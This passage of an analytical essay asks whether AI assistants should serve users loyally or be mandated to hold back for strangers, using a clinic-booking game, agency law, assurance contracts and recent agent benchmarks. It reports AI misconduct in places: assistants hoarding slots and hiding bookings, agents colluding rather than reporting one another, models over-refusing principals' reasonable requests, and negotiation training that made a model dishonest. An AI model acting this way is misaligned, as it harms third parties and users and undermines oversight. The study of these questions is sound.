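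The later history is ambiguous too. Helmets in the National Hockey League went from very rare in the mid-1960s to almost universal, and Wise and Scott model players' decisions as responding both to their peers and to a league mandate.

Schelling also noticed that compulsion can change what an action means to other people. Someone who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but a baseball player doesn't look timid in the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a person whose assistant always gives way might look like a pushover today but merely law-abiding under a mandate. The mandate would remove that disadvantage of restraint even for users who don't care how long other people wait.

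People may also respond to compulsion by changing something the rule does not cover. *Regulatory Protective Measures and Risky Behavior* (Chong and Restrepo, 2017) found that hockey players took more risks when a league forced them to wear visors. Similarly, a patient limited to one slot might exaggerate her symptoms to get an earlier one.

### How large a penalty each view requires

Schelling draws much the same distinction as Sen. People will keep up some better outcomes once they expect them, while others require coercion or an enforceable contract. At the clinic, how much punishment a mandate needs depends on which kind of outcome it seeks.

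An *expected penalty* is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. To keep Anna from hoarding, it has to be greater than what she would gain by it. That gain is always 1 with the dilemma payoffs, and (2 + x) − (1 + 3x), or 1 − 2x, with the assurance payoffs.

| Share of others restrained (x) | Dilemma: expected penalty must exceed | Assurance: expected penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
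| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¼ | 1 | 0.5 |
| ½ | 1 | 0 |
| ¾ | 1 | no penalty needed |
| 1 | 1 | no penalty needed |

At the start, when nobody else holds back, both views call for the same penalty. With assurance payoffs, the state could reduce it as compliance rose and drop it once most people complied and expected others to continue. With dilemma payoffs, it could never do either. If inspectors caught one hoarder in twenty, the fine would have to be worth more than 20 on Anna's scale, however many other patients complied. If loyal assistants were illegal to sell, the trouble and risk of getting one might be enough of a penalty without a fine.

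The gap stays at 1 because of the particular payoffs chosen here. Schelling points out that the advantage of staying outside an agreement can grow as more people join it. If other whalers restrict their catch, for example, one who doesn't may find more whales. The same could happen at the clinic, because a hoarding assistant has more slots to choose from when the others take only one each. If hoarding alone were worth 5 to Anna instead of 4, her gain from hoarding would be 1 + x, and the penalty needed to deter her would double as compliance rose from nobody to everybody.

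Even with dilemma payoffs, the law can benefit people who obey it while some others don't. Restraint is worth 1 + 2x to Anna, where x is the share of others who comply, so if more than half comply, she gets more than the 2 she would get with no mandate. Evaders would do better still, and Schelling expects people in Anna's position to resent them.

A likely enough punishment can also make someone with the dilemma ranking behave like someone with the assurance ranking. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, gives an example using Thomas Hobbes's "Foole", who breaks agreements when he expects to profit. The Foole gets 6 if he cheats undetected, −2 if the sovereign catches and kills him, and 4 if both sides cooperate. If he thinks the chance of detection is 3/8, he values cheating at 6 × 5/8 − 2 × 3/8 = 3, so he prefers to cooperate. If he thought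 the chance was below 1/4, he would cheat again, so patients like him would go back to hoarding during a month without inspections.

### From cars to assistants

The structure of Gogoll and Müller's argument transfers to assistants, but their maxim transfers poorly. In a crash, "all people affected" are a few people who might each lose the same thing. An assistant told to minimise harm to everyone its actions affect would have a weight of w = 1 and would resemble Russell's robot that leaves for Somalia. The argument for compulsion needs only a rule that leaves everyone better off than universal selfishness does, and a one-slot limit could meet that condition.

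The stakes are also much lower for assistants than for cars. Johanna would plausibly protect her own life even if every other car were impartial, and Contissa and colleagues cite surveys in which people approved of impartial cars but preferred to ride in protective ones. It is less plausible that every patient would insist on three spare appointments when nobody else had any. Krügel suggests from a German survey that even on the road the conflict may be milder when people face risks instead of certain death. The assurance ranking is therefore more plausible for assistants than for cars. If that ranking turns out to be rare, the low stakes also make harsh penalties harder to justify.

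Few passengers would ever be in a crash where their car's ethics setting mattered, whereas an assistant might give way to strangers several times a day. Over a year, a user with ordinary needs would often lose a little and often benefit from other people's restraint, so her gains and losses could even out, which is impossible for someone who dies in a crash. But she would also be reminded of what she gives up far more often than a passenger would, and each reminder would tempt her to evade the law.

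Finally, the harm an assistant does is much harder to see than the harm a car does. After a fatal crash, investigators can ask how the car was set, but when a late cancellation leaves an appointment unused, the patients who waited longer never learn why. Schelling notes that enforcement usually depends on whether anyone can monitor individual choices or only their total. A referee can immediately see a player without a helmet. A clinic can notice four bookings in Anna's name, but if her assistant makes one booking at each of four clinics, none of them sees anything unusual.

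## The argument for loyal assistants and no mandate

Most people who defend loyal assistants fear that an assistant will serve the company that made it. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) point out in *AI loyalty* that a search tool or voice assistant may steer users towards whatever pays its developer, while the users assume it is finding them the best value. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise such conflicts of interest, disclose the ones that remain, and put the user's interests first. To people with this fear, a law that makes every assistant hold back for strangers only adds another party for it to serve when it should be working for its user.

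The work in this section suggests three reasons to think a uniform mandate is unnecessary, though none of the writers set out to argue against one. A loyal assistant might already reflect its user's concern for other people. The law of agency might already combine loyalty with enough protection for outsiders. And if everybody had a loyal assistant, the assistants might restrain one another.

### Loyalty to the user's own values

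In one of Russell's examples of excessive loyalty, a man has accidentally agreed to two dinners on the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with a visiting secretary-general. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that true loyalty means reflecting the user's values, etiquette and general preferences about how to behave. Few husbands would want someone else's plane delayed to cover their own mistake, so an assistant that did this would serve its user badly.

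On this view, an assistant should give other people's interests the same weight, w, that its user does. If Anna counts a stranger's loss half as much as an equal gain of her own, her assistant should too. She may get less convenient appointments as a result, but only where she would have chosen them herself.

Aguirre and colleagues describe several ways to build an assistant that considers other people. Simple assistants would come with ordinary manners, which users would implicitly accept by adopting the product. More advanced ones could let users set how much their own interests count against other people's, "with some required minimum weight accorded to the latter". A very capable assistant could learn the weight from its user's decisions, within some hard ethical limits. If a request seemed to go against the user's own morals, it could ask her to reflect, then wait for her further instructions.

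Loyal assistants would suit conditional cooperators particularly well. An assistant that understood Anna's assurance ranking would book one slot when it expected most other patients to do the same, and several when it did not. Evaders could not exploit it as they could an assistant that always books one slot.

But the assistant would have trouble learning that ranking from her bookings, because while nearly everyone hoards, they look the same whichever ranking she has. An assistant that learned from them would keep hoarding. Instead, it would have to ask her what she would want if other patients held back, and then find out whether they were. Her behaviour before she had an assistant is also a poor guide, because she may have booked only one slot out of scruple or because booking four would have taken all afternoon.

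A user with little concern for others is a more serious problem. If Anna gives other people no weight, an assistant that reflects her values is the loyal robot Russell described. Aguirre and colleagues concede that their arrangement "would do nothing to mitigate the amoral actions of bad actors". They think this is inevitable when powerful AI serves people who have considerable liberty, and they expect new laws and norms to develop, often after newsworthy transgressions. But hoarding appointments is unlikely to make the news, and the people who do it need not be especially bad.

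When each assistant reflects its user's values, considerate people lose out and inconsiderate people benefit from their restraint. Suppose 40 per cent of the clinic's patients care enough to hold back whatever others do, and the rest don't care at all. With the original payoffs, which count only appointments, the patients who hold back get 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, less than the 2 they would get if everyone hoarded. The indifferent patients get 2.8.

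The required minimum weight could prevent this if it were high enough to rule out hoarding. Aguirre and colleagues do not say who would require it. If the law did, the minimum would be a mild uniform mandate, like a legal minimum on the ethical knob. If a single company did, users indifferent to other people could switch to another company's assistant. Aguirre and colleagues doubt that market pressure would be enough to spread even loyalty, which benefits the buyer, because consumers have often cared more about speed, convenience and price. Restraint, which benefits strangers, would presumably be harder to sell.

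### What agency law protects

Brokers, lawyers and company employees act for someone else, called the principal, and the law of agency governs how they do it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that agents owe their principal a duty of loyalty in everything connected with the relationship. They may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, support the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for anyone else's purposes. Because of this duty, the principal doesn't have to anticipate every way an agent might exploit a gap in the instructions.

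Courts have worked with these rules for a long time, which makes them an attractive model for AI. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) proposes training AI agents to be loyal to the principal except where an action breaks the law. In one of its examples, an agent looking for a phonograph under $500 finds two sellers of the same model. It picks the more expensive one because that seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, which the agent's developer trained it to value. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. By the same standard, an assistant would be disloyal if it gave up Anna's spare slots for strangers without her agreement.

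In another version of the example, the agent picks the expensive seller because the platform that runs it has told it to favour certain sellers. Either way, the user sees a phonograph that cost more than it had to. If assistants may sacrifice their users' interests for good causes, a company can disguise its own interests as a good cause, which is a good practical argument for strict loyalty. The argument is strong against a law that requires assistants to give strangers some weight w, because users would find the weight almost impossible to check, but it is much weaker against a limit of one appointment.

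Riedl and Desai stress that agency law protects outsiders as well as principals. An agent who hides that they are acting for someone else can be held personally to the contract, and an agent who exceeds their authority can be sued for the loss. Without such rules, people would be reluctant to deal with agents. Riedl and Desai apply this to bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations, which raises the price for diners and leaves the restaurant with an empty table if nobody turns up. They want AI agents to disclose whom they represent, so that a restaurant can turn away resellers and still accept a booking from a regular customer's assistant. Similarly, a clinic that knew all four bookings were for Anna could refuse three of them.

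But disclosure protects the clinic more than it protects the other patients. Agency law mostly concerns outsiders who deal with the agent, such as sellers and restaurants. The patients who wait longer because of Anna don't deal with her assistant, so they have no contract to enforce, and nobody has lied to them. If the clinic doesn't object to her bookings, only the general law could help these patients, and in this example it doesn't forbid hoarding. How well the model of loyalty within the law works therefore depends on how good that law is.

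Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems of AI agents but rejects "single-minded loyalty" as the goal, because an agent aligned with one person may harm other people. An agent that runs an online shop might discriminate unfairly on price or stock products that badly damage the environment. Kolt also cites the legal scholar Paula Dalley's observation that delegation increases risks to the public, partly because the principal can do more and partly because an agent may do things the principal would not. Anna, who would never spend an afternoon on the phone to get four appointments, illustrates both. Kolt gives a reason to go beyond loyalty but leaves open whose interests an agent should serve.

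In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for neglecting how agency law protects third parties. By third parties they mean people who make contracts through an agent, while Kolt is concerned with the public outside the deal, so they disagree less than it seems. Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to treat software as if it were a human agent. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid. They would avoid these harms through better training and through the interfaces between programs, which can already verify who is buying and whether they can pay. They call their approach "soft law", meaning expectations that governments do not directly enforce.

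A booking system that checked each patient's identity and allowed one appointment per complaint would fit this approach. It would work even if the patients' assistants were selfish, so a mandate on assistants adds little when a clinic has the ability and a reason to run such a system. A mandate would add more if Anna could spread her bookings over four clinics that share no records, or if a business profited from the behaviour that harms other people.

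### Hanson's reply to Russell

Hanson rejects the assumption that things would turn out badly if everyone had a loyal assistant. In his review on Overcoming Bias, he objects that Russell seems to imagine a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, so Harriet's robot could not easily steal, jump queues or exploit loopholes. Hanson concludes that smart robots would cause no more cheating than smart human servants do.

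He also points out that under Russell's compromise, any extra weight on Harriet's interests could still lead her robot to cut in line for her. He is right, since an assistant with w below 1 will sometimes do more harm than good, but the weight limits how much more. The assistant goes ahead only if the user's gain g is greater than w × h, so the loss h it imposes on others is always less than g/w. That limit is twice the user's gain at w = ½ and about 1.1 times at w = 0.9. A loyal assistant has no such limit apart from the law and any that other people's assistants may impose.

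Hanson's claim amounts to a challenge to the payoff of 2 that Anna and Ben each get in the clinic game when both have loyal assistants. They get 2 because both assistants hoard. Suppose instead that Ben's assistant would probably notice Anna's spare bookings and penalize her for them. If the expected penalty were greater than 1, her assistant would book a single slot purely for her benefit. Ben's would do the same, and each of them would get 3 minus the loss from keeping watch. If that loss were below 1, universal loyalty would be better than it is in the original table. If it were also smaller than the loss from enforcing a mandate, the mandate would be unnecessary.

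Hanson's argument is most convincing in cases like a supermarket queue, where everyone can see a robot push in, and the people behind it know they have lost a place and can send it to the back. Mutual protection can also work against harms that are trivial for each victim. Aguirre and colleagues note that spam filters overpower spammers by sharing information about which messages are spam, and suggest that loyal assistants could help users with common interests coordinate in a similar way.

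However, spam arrives in the victim's own inbox, and a better filter helps each person who uses it. A patient who waits longer does not see the booking that caused the delay and gains very little from exposing it. Suppose Anna's spare bookings reduce the wellbeing of a thousand other patients by 30 units in total, or 0.03 each. Ben is one of those patients, and he would lose 0.1 by having his assistant trace and report the bookings. A loyal assistant would not report them, because Ben would lose more than he gained. If the assistant gave the other patients a weight of even 0.01, preventing their losses would add about 0.3 to the benefit, and it would make the report. Loyal assistants therefore have little reason to police harms that are spread thinly, because doing so mainly helps strangers.

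Hanson expects assistants to coordinate, and a thousand of them could share the burden of making a report so that each one's share was tiny. But each user would do slightly better by leaving it to the others. Users would also be agreeing to report behaviour that their own assistants engage in. They might all prefer a world without hoarding, but the agreement would still have to be enforced.

Detection may also achieve little when the harm is legal. Kolt thinks using AI agents to monitor other AI agents is promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. He adds that monitoring identifies problems without penalising or preventing them, though he acknowledges that being watched may change behaviour. Ben's assistant could complain to the clinic, but the clinic has no rule against what Anna did. It could refuse favours to her assistant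 in future, but in a large city the two may never deal with each other again. Kolt also warns that agents may collude, and assistants that all benefit from hoarding might ignore one another's bookings rather than report them.

The comparison with human servants also has a weakness, because a strictly loyal assistant lacks a servant's own regard for other people. That regard can make a servant ashamed to jump a queue, or lead them to refuse or to tell the neighbours about the request.

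Hanson's objection therefore works well against a broad mandate. The payoff of 2 is probably too pessimistic where people can see a harm, know who suffers from it and can retaliate. That payoff is more plausible for harms that are legal, spread over many people and hard to trace, and a mandate could cover only those.

### The 2026 loyalty experiments

Researchers have recently begun to measure how loyal AI agents are and to train them to be more loyal. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats loyalty as control of information. A loyal agent should not reveal facts that the other side could use against its principal, such as a tenant's maximum rent, and should not let manipulative claims change its decisions. The benchmark has 10,298 examples, covering bargaining, complaints, applications and several kinds of advice. In the tests for leaks, another language model reads the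 agent's replies and tries to work out the principal's secrets.

They trained three small models with two rewards. One was progress on the principal's task minus half the leakage, and the other was for sound decisions based on legitimate evidence. They also tested two leading commercial models without training them. The scores below are percentages.

| Model | Leakage | Progress on the user's task | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
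|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 65.0 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, before and after training | 57.7 → 19.0 | 52.5 → 59.5 | 53.7 → 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | 37.0 → 5.6 | 58.1 → 62.8 | 58.6 → 71.3 |
| Marin-8B, before and after | 56.6 → 13.0 | 51.5 → 62.5 | 51.6 → 80.5 |

Training made all three models much better at keeping secrets and somewhat better at their tasks. None of these scores measures what the other side lost. Huang and colleagues specify that third-party welfare and legal duties to disclose information take priority over loyalty, but their benchmark leaves out cases where disclosure is compulsory. They also checked whether the agents had learned to mislead people instead of keeping quiet. In samples of 500 replies from each model, taken before and after training, at most 3.1 per cent contained false or misleading statements,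 and training changed the rate little. This gives some reassurance about lying, but honest agents can still bargain very hard.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on a similar problem. In one example, an agent selling a used car must not reveal that the owner would take $12,000, but must still carry out the owner's legitimate requests. Li and Shi call a failure to serve the principal "harm". Nine models, including Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-70B, failed in fewer than 20 per cent of trials. GPT-5 failed in 71 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75 per cent, mostly because they refused the principal's reasonable requests. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers.

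A prompt with seven rules about loyalty helped some of the better models but not those that refused too much. Li and Shi also trained smaller models to imitate a larger one that had the prompt. Failures by the main smaller model fell from about 48 to 39 out of 108, but the improvement was statistically significant in only one of the two AI judges' scores. Li and Shi concluded that agents face a structural trade-off between leaking secrets and refusing too much. Huang and colleagues later tested their trained Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark. Training had reduced its unjustified refusals from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent and its leaks from 12.0 to 10.2 per cent. The trade-off may therefore be less rigid than Li and Shi thought, although this result comes from one small model.

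Li and Shi score whether an agent protects the confidences of third parties, such as the names of other witnesses to an incident, but not what the other side loses. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring that, with a test based on five duties from agency law. In this test, loyalty means never binding the principal to terms worse than their limit, and candor means making no false factual claims on the principal's behalf. But an agent can breach candor and still count as a "faithful success", because the benchmark reports candor separately.

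The best hint of how loyalty might harm other people comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Li and Shi quote. Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. It dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. This is one company's account of one change, but it suggests that training an agent to bargain well and resist scams can make it treat other people worse.

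The experiments also raise a problem for Hanson's argument. Much of the loyalty researchers are training is the ability to keep a user's affairs private, and Ben's assistant cannot police bookings that Anna's assistant conceals. To test his argument directly, researchers would have to run many loyal agents on one booking system and count the wasted appointments. Huang and colleagues, and Li and Shi, instead scored how well an agent served its principal against a single counterparty.

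## Reaching general adoption without a law

Before Anna's assistant holds back, she needs a reason to expect that other people's assistants will too. A law could give her one, but so could a contract, a booking service or the assistants' own software.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that must build a dike before the river floods. Each resident gains 900 if everybody works on it and 950 if the others build it without him. If he works and they don't, he loses 100. He does best to stay at home whatever the others do, but he is free riding only if they work. If he expects them to stay at home too, he stays at home to avoid wasting his effort.

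The mayor can remove that second worry without forcing anyone, by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up at the town hall. Nobody then risks losing 100, though each resident could still gain an extra 50 by letting the others do the work.

Gabriel and colleagues think AI assistants could make such collective action problems either worse or better. Assistants that serve only their users would give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests, without the social norms and concern for reputation that usually restrain them. Software that buys up tickets for resale already works like this. But assistants could also mediate between users, or help gather the critical mass of cooperators that many joint projects need to start. Gabriel and colleagues accept that a law can solve some of these problems, such as whether to pay for things in shops, but they doubt that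 anyone could list the right constraints in advance for the many problems whose solutions depend on context.

### Restraint only towards restrained assistants

An assistant could follow Gauthier's conditional disposition, holding back only when it deals with others that do the same. Macintosh explains that a person with this disposition defects against habitual defectors, so they can't exploit her, and also against people who cooperate with everybody, because they will cooperate whatever she does. Macintosh's objection that she could drop the disposition at the last moment doesn't apply to a program that its user can no longer change.

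An assistant that followed Gauthier's theory exactly would take advantage of the most considerate assistants it met. A designer could instead make it cooperate with any assistant that will cooperate with it. But if two such assistants meet, each may wait for the other to commit first, which Macintosh calls "the circularity problem".

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published a way around this circularity in 2004. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes his example, CliqueBot, which compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. CliqueBot avoids the circularity because it doesn't have to predict what the other program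 will do.

Suppose Anna and Ben have the original dilemma payoffs and both submit CliqueBot to book for them. The programs match, so both hold back and each person gets 3. If Anna submits anything else, Ben's program hoards and she gets 2 at most. The same is true for Ben. This is a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by submitting a different one. This particular pair leads even two entirely selfish people to hold back without a fine. But two programs that always hoard are also a program equilibrium, so Anna and Ben still have to settle on the better one.

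CliqueBot would be useless between rival products, since it defects against any program whose code differs from its own. A later program, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. DupocBot can also cooperate with programs written differently from itself, and no program can exploit it.

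Nobody can yet prove such things about a large language model, but an assistant could write a short booking program and show that to other assistants. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models understand such programs. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. That accuracy might be enough for Anna, because with assurance payoffs she needs only a better than even chance that the other assistant will hold back. However, a company that wanted to pass off a hoarding assistant as a restrained one would write code to mislead the assistants reading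 it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other, and told some to deceive. They then simulated a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. In a more complicated game of collecting coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their own payoff displaced both kinds. After the first round, the programs relied less on reading each other's code and more on how the other side had played before. Such a record is little help to Anna if her assistant and Ben's never compete for a slot again.

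Assistants would usually know less about one another than these programs do. They might be able to question another assistant without seeing its code, or know only that it uses the same underlying model. Duclaux and colleagues simulated prisoner's dilemmas with partial information like this. The more the programs knew about each other, the more cooperation could last in equilibrium, and the more emerged as successful programs spread. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) derives a related threshold for two-player games. Selfish learners switch from defecting towards cooperating once their behaviour depends strongly enough on each other's internal settings.

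All this work is about pairs, but hoarding slots at a clinic affects every patient at once. Anna's assistant can't take four slots from Ben without affecting the other patients' choices. It would have to estimate what share of all the assistants were holding back, and hold back too if that share was above her threshold. Checking one assistant at a time works better in a negotiation, because only the other side gains if an assistant bargains less hard.

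### A mediator that acts for everyone who joins

A *mediator* is a third party that people can ask to choose on their behalf. It announces beforehand what it will do, depending on who joins. Suppose a booking service makes Anna and Ben an offer. If both join, it will book one slot for each. If only one of them joins, it will hoard for that person. With the dilemma payoffs, Anna gets:

| | Ben joins | Ben hoards | Ben holds back without joining |
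|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna joins** | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Anna hoards** | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Joining is never worse for her than hoarding, and is better than hoarding if Ben joins too. She has to trust the service to do what it announced, but she doesn't have to trust Ben.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested mediators and other aids to cooperation with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-person public goods game, and were told to maximise their own points. The models proposed mediators, voted on which to use, and then decided whether to delegate to the winner. In another condition, they did the same with contracts, under which players pay each other depending on what they do. At the clinic, for example, Anna and Ben could agree that if either hoards, that person owes the other 1.5.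 Hoarding gains each of them only 1, so neither would hoard.

In the results below, 0 per cent means the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners, with records of their past play | 23–32% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

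Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users moving to whichever models scored best. The average payoff fell to 2 per cent with no arrangement, but rose to almost 100 per cent with mediators, contracts or repeated play. So competition for users can favour cooperative assistants under these arrangements, though it would ordinarily favour loyal ones. The poor result for records of past play is evidence against Hanson's hope that assistants in a large city would make one another behave well.

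Mediation did worse in the public goods game, which most resembles the clinic, than in the prisoner's dilemma. The models' proposals were less likely to make delegating worthwhile, and the players agreed on a mediator less often. That game had only three players, while a clinic has thousands of patients. A mediator that restrained its members only if every patient joined would never start. If it started once 80 per cent had joined, a patient with the dilemma payoffs would get 3.6 by staying out and hoarding, but only 2.6 by joining.

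### Pledges that bind once enough people have signed

The mayor's announcement is an *assurance contract*, an agreement that takes effect only if enough people sign it. At the clinic, an organiser could publish a pledge to keep to one slot that would take effect only if 60 per cent of patients signed it before a deadline. Providers would then lock every signer's assistant to one slot. If too few patients signed, nobody would have to keep to one slot.

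What happens next depends on how patients rank the outcomes. At 60 per cent, a patient with assurance payoffs gets 2.8 from holding back and would get 2.6 from hoarding, so she is glad she signed. A patient with dilemma payoffs gets 2.2 from holding back, a little more than the 2 she had before, but she would get 3.2 if she hadn't signed. The pledge therefore gives conditional cooperators all the assurance they need, but selfish patients do better if other people sign and they don't.

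An assurance contract can fail even if everyone wants it to succeed. Tabarrok points out that if signing takes a little trouble, people who expect too few signatures won't bother, so there will be too few. His solution, the *dominant assurance contract*, pays a bonus to those who signed if the contract fails.

His example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) is a project that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. Under the contract, each pays $80, but only if all ten sign. If anyone refuses, the organiser pays each signer $5. A person who signs therefore gains $20 if the other nine sign and $5 if any of them refuses, while a person who refuses gains nothing. Signing is better whatever the others do, so all ten sign and the organiser never has to pay the $5.

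But this relies on every signature being necessary. Suppose the contract needs only nine, at about $89 each. A signer gains $11, while someone who lets nine others sign gets the whole $100. Tabarrok shows that exactly nine people signing is then an equilibrium, so the project still goes ahead, but each of the ten would prefer to be the one who doesn't sign.

Experiments suggest that bonuses help and that assurance alone is often not enough. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, gave groups of ten students two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for projects that were always worth more than this to the group. When students were offered only a refund if the group fell short, groups succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time. A 20 per cent bonus on refunded pledges raised this to 60.5 per cent, and a bonus only for pledges made in the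 first minute raised it to 67 per cent, though the difference between the two bonuses was not statistically significant. Without a bonus, students who saw little money come in early were less likely to contribute later. Cason and colleagues interpret this as conditional cooperation, which can sustain a campaign but can also stop one that starts slowly.

A newer experiment by the same three economists resembles the clinic more closely, because people who refused to take part could earn more than those who agreed. In the second half of the sessions, groups reached the required number of participants nearly twice as often with a bonus as without one, according to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026).

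Organisers outside a laboratory don't know how much each person values success. In one of Tabarrok's models, people's valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the organiser's most profitable contract succeeds only half the time, even if the project costs nothing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. A clinic that wanted shorter waits rather than a profit could choose easier terms, but it would have to pay the bonuses whenever its pledge failed.

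### Rival providers, people without assistants and people who never sign

Anna's assistant can make its restraint depend on Ben's only if it can tell what Ben's will do, and rival companies have good reasons not to show each other how their products work. Assistants from the same company could recognise one another more easily, so restraint might begin among the customers of one large provider. An independent inspector could certify products from different companies, with or without a law.

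Gabriel and colleagues warn that providers might also compete over how firmly their assistants can commit. They use the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. An assistant can gain a similar advantage when a pledge has a threshold below 100 per cent. If Ben's assistant commits early and irrevocably to not signing, the other patients have to find enough signatures without him, and he benefits from their restraint.

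People without an assistant can't verify anyone's code or hand their bookings to a mediator. Gabriel and colleagues expect that assistants may make it easier for users to arrange things with each other than with anyone else, which may lead users to favour one another. Tewolde and colleagues caution that cooperation among some agents can be collusion against the rest. At the clinic, a patient who books by phone also gets a shorter wait if the assistants agree to keep to one slot each, but she waits longer than before if they agree to pass cancelled appointments among themselves before the clinic can offer them to anyone else.

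Finally, some patients will never sign. If fewer than half refuse and everyone else signs and complies, a patient with assurance payoffs has no reason to leave because of the refusals. If more than half refuse, a pledge with a threshold high enough to reassure her could not take effect. A law could then bind those who refused, but they would be the majority, and most of them might have the dilemma ranking.

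## Whether users would accept restraint if others did: the evidence

Researchers can't tell from Anna's bookings which ranking she has while nearly everyone hoards, so they have to find out what people would do if others held back. Economists have a good method for this in small games about money. There is much less evidence about AI assistants.

### What people give when others give

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four. Each student got 20 tokens, worth real money, and could keep them or put some into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, including the person who gave it:

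payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

Giving a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 and earns the group 1.6 in total, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma when payoffs are measured in tokens. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32, compared with 20 if nobody gives. Someone who keeps everything while the other three give everything gets 44, and someone who gives everything while the others give nothing gets 8.

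Fischbacher and colleagues wanted to separate selfish students from those who just expected nothing from the others. They had each student fill in a 21-row table with what she would give if the others gave an average of 0, 1, and so on up to 20. She also made one ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do. A die roll then selected one student in each group whose table would count, and the other three students' ordinary contributions determined which row applied. Each student's choice in any row could therefore cost her money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

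Thirteen students, about 30 per cent, wrote 0 in every row, as someone who cared only about money would. They were *free riders*, people who contribute nothing regardless of what others do. Twenty-two students, half the total, were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more as the others gave more. Another six matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

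This was a small experiment, but the result has held up. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications, with more than 7,000 observations in total. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed amount whatever the others did. On average, 62 per cent were conditional cooperators, according to *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), itself a large replication by researchers in Lausanne.

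The rarity of unconditional giving is a clue to people's motives. CORE Econ's *Social preferences*, part of an online textbook, analyses two farmers with the same payoffs as Anna and Ben in the original clinic game. If one farmer cares enough about the other's income, cooperating is his best choice whatever the other does. Suppose Anna likewise adds w times Ben's payoff to her own. If Ben holds back, restraint is worth 3 + 3w to her and hoarding 4 + w. If he hoards, restraint is worth 1 + 4w and hoarding 2 + 2w. In both cases restraint is better when w is above one half and worse when it is below, so with these payoffs simple altruism never makes her a conditional cooperator.

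A dislike of unequal outcomes can produce the assurance ranking. Suppose Anna instead loses half a point for every point of difference between her payoff and Ben's. Hoarding alone is then worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 to her, less than the 3 she gets from mutual restraint. Being the only one to hold back is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, less than the 2 she gets if both hoard. If most conditional cooperators share this dislike, they want a mandate to ensure that nobody else gets ahead by ignoring it.

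### Why the laboratory shares are probably too high

A person could count as a conditional cooperator in these experiments while giving less than the others. Of the 44 conditional cooperators in Zurich, four matched the others exactly in every row. Most deviated in the selfish direction, and only 11.9 per cent of the group's entries were higher than the amount the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues expected this selfish bias to wear cooperation down if the game were repeated. A person who gives 12 tokens when everyone else gives 20 might, at the clinic, want two slots when everyone else takes one. She would feel some strain under a one-slot rule, though less than a free rider would. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) identified about a quarter of their participants as a distinct group of "strong" conditional cooperators in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*.

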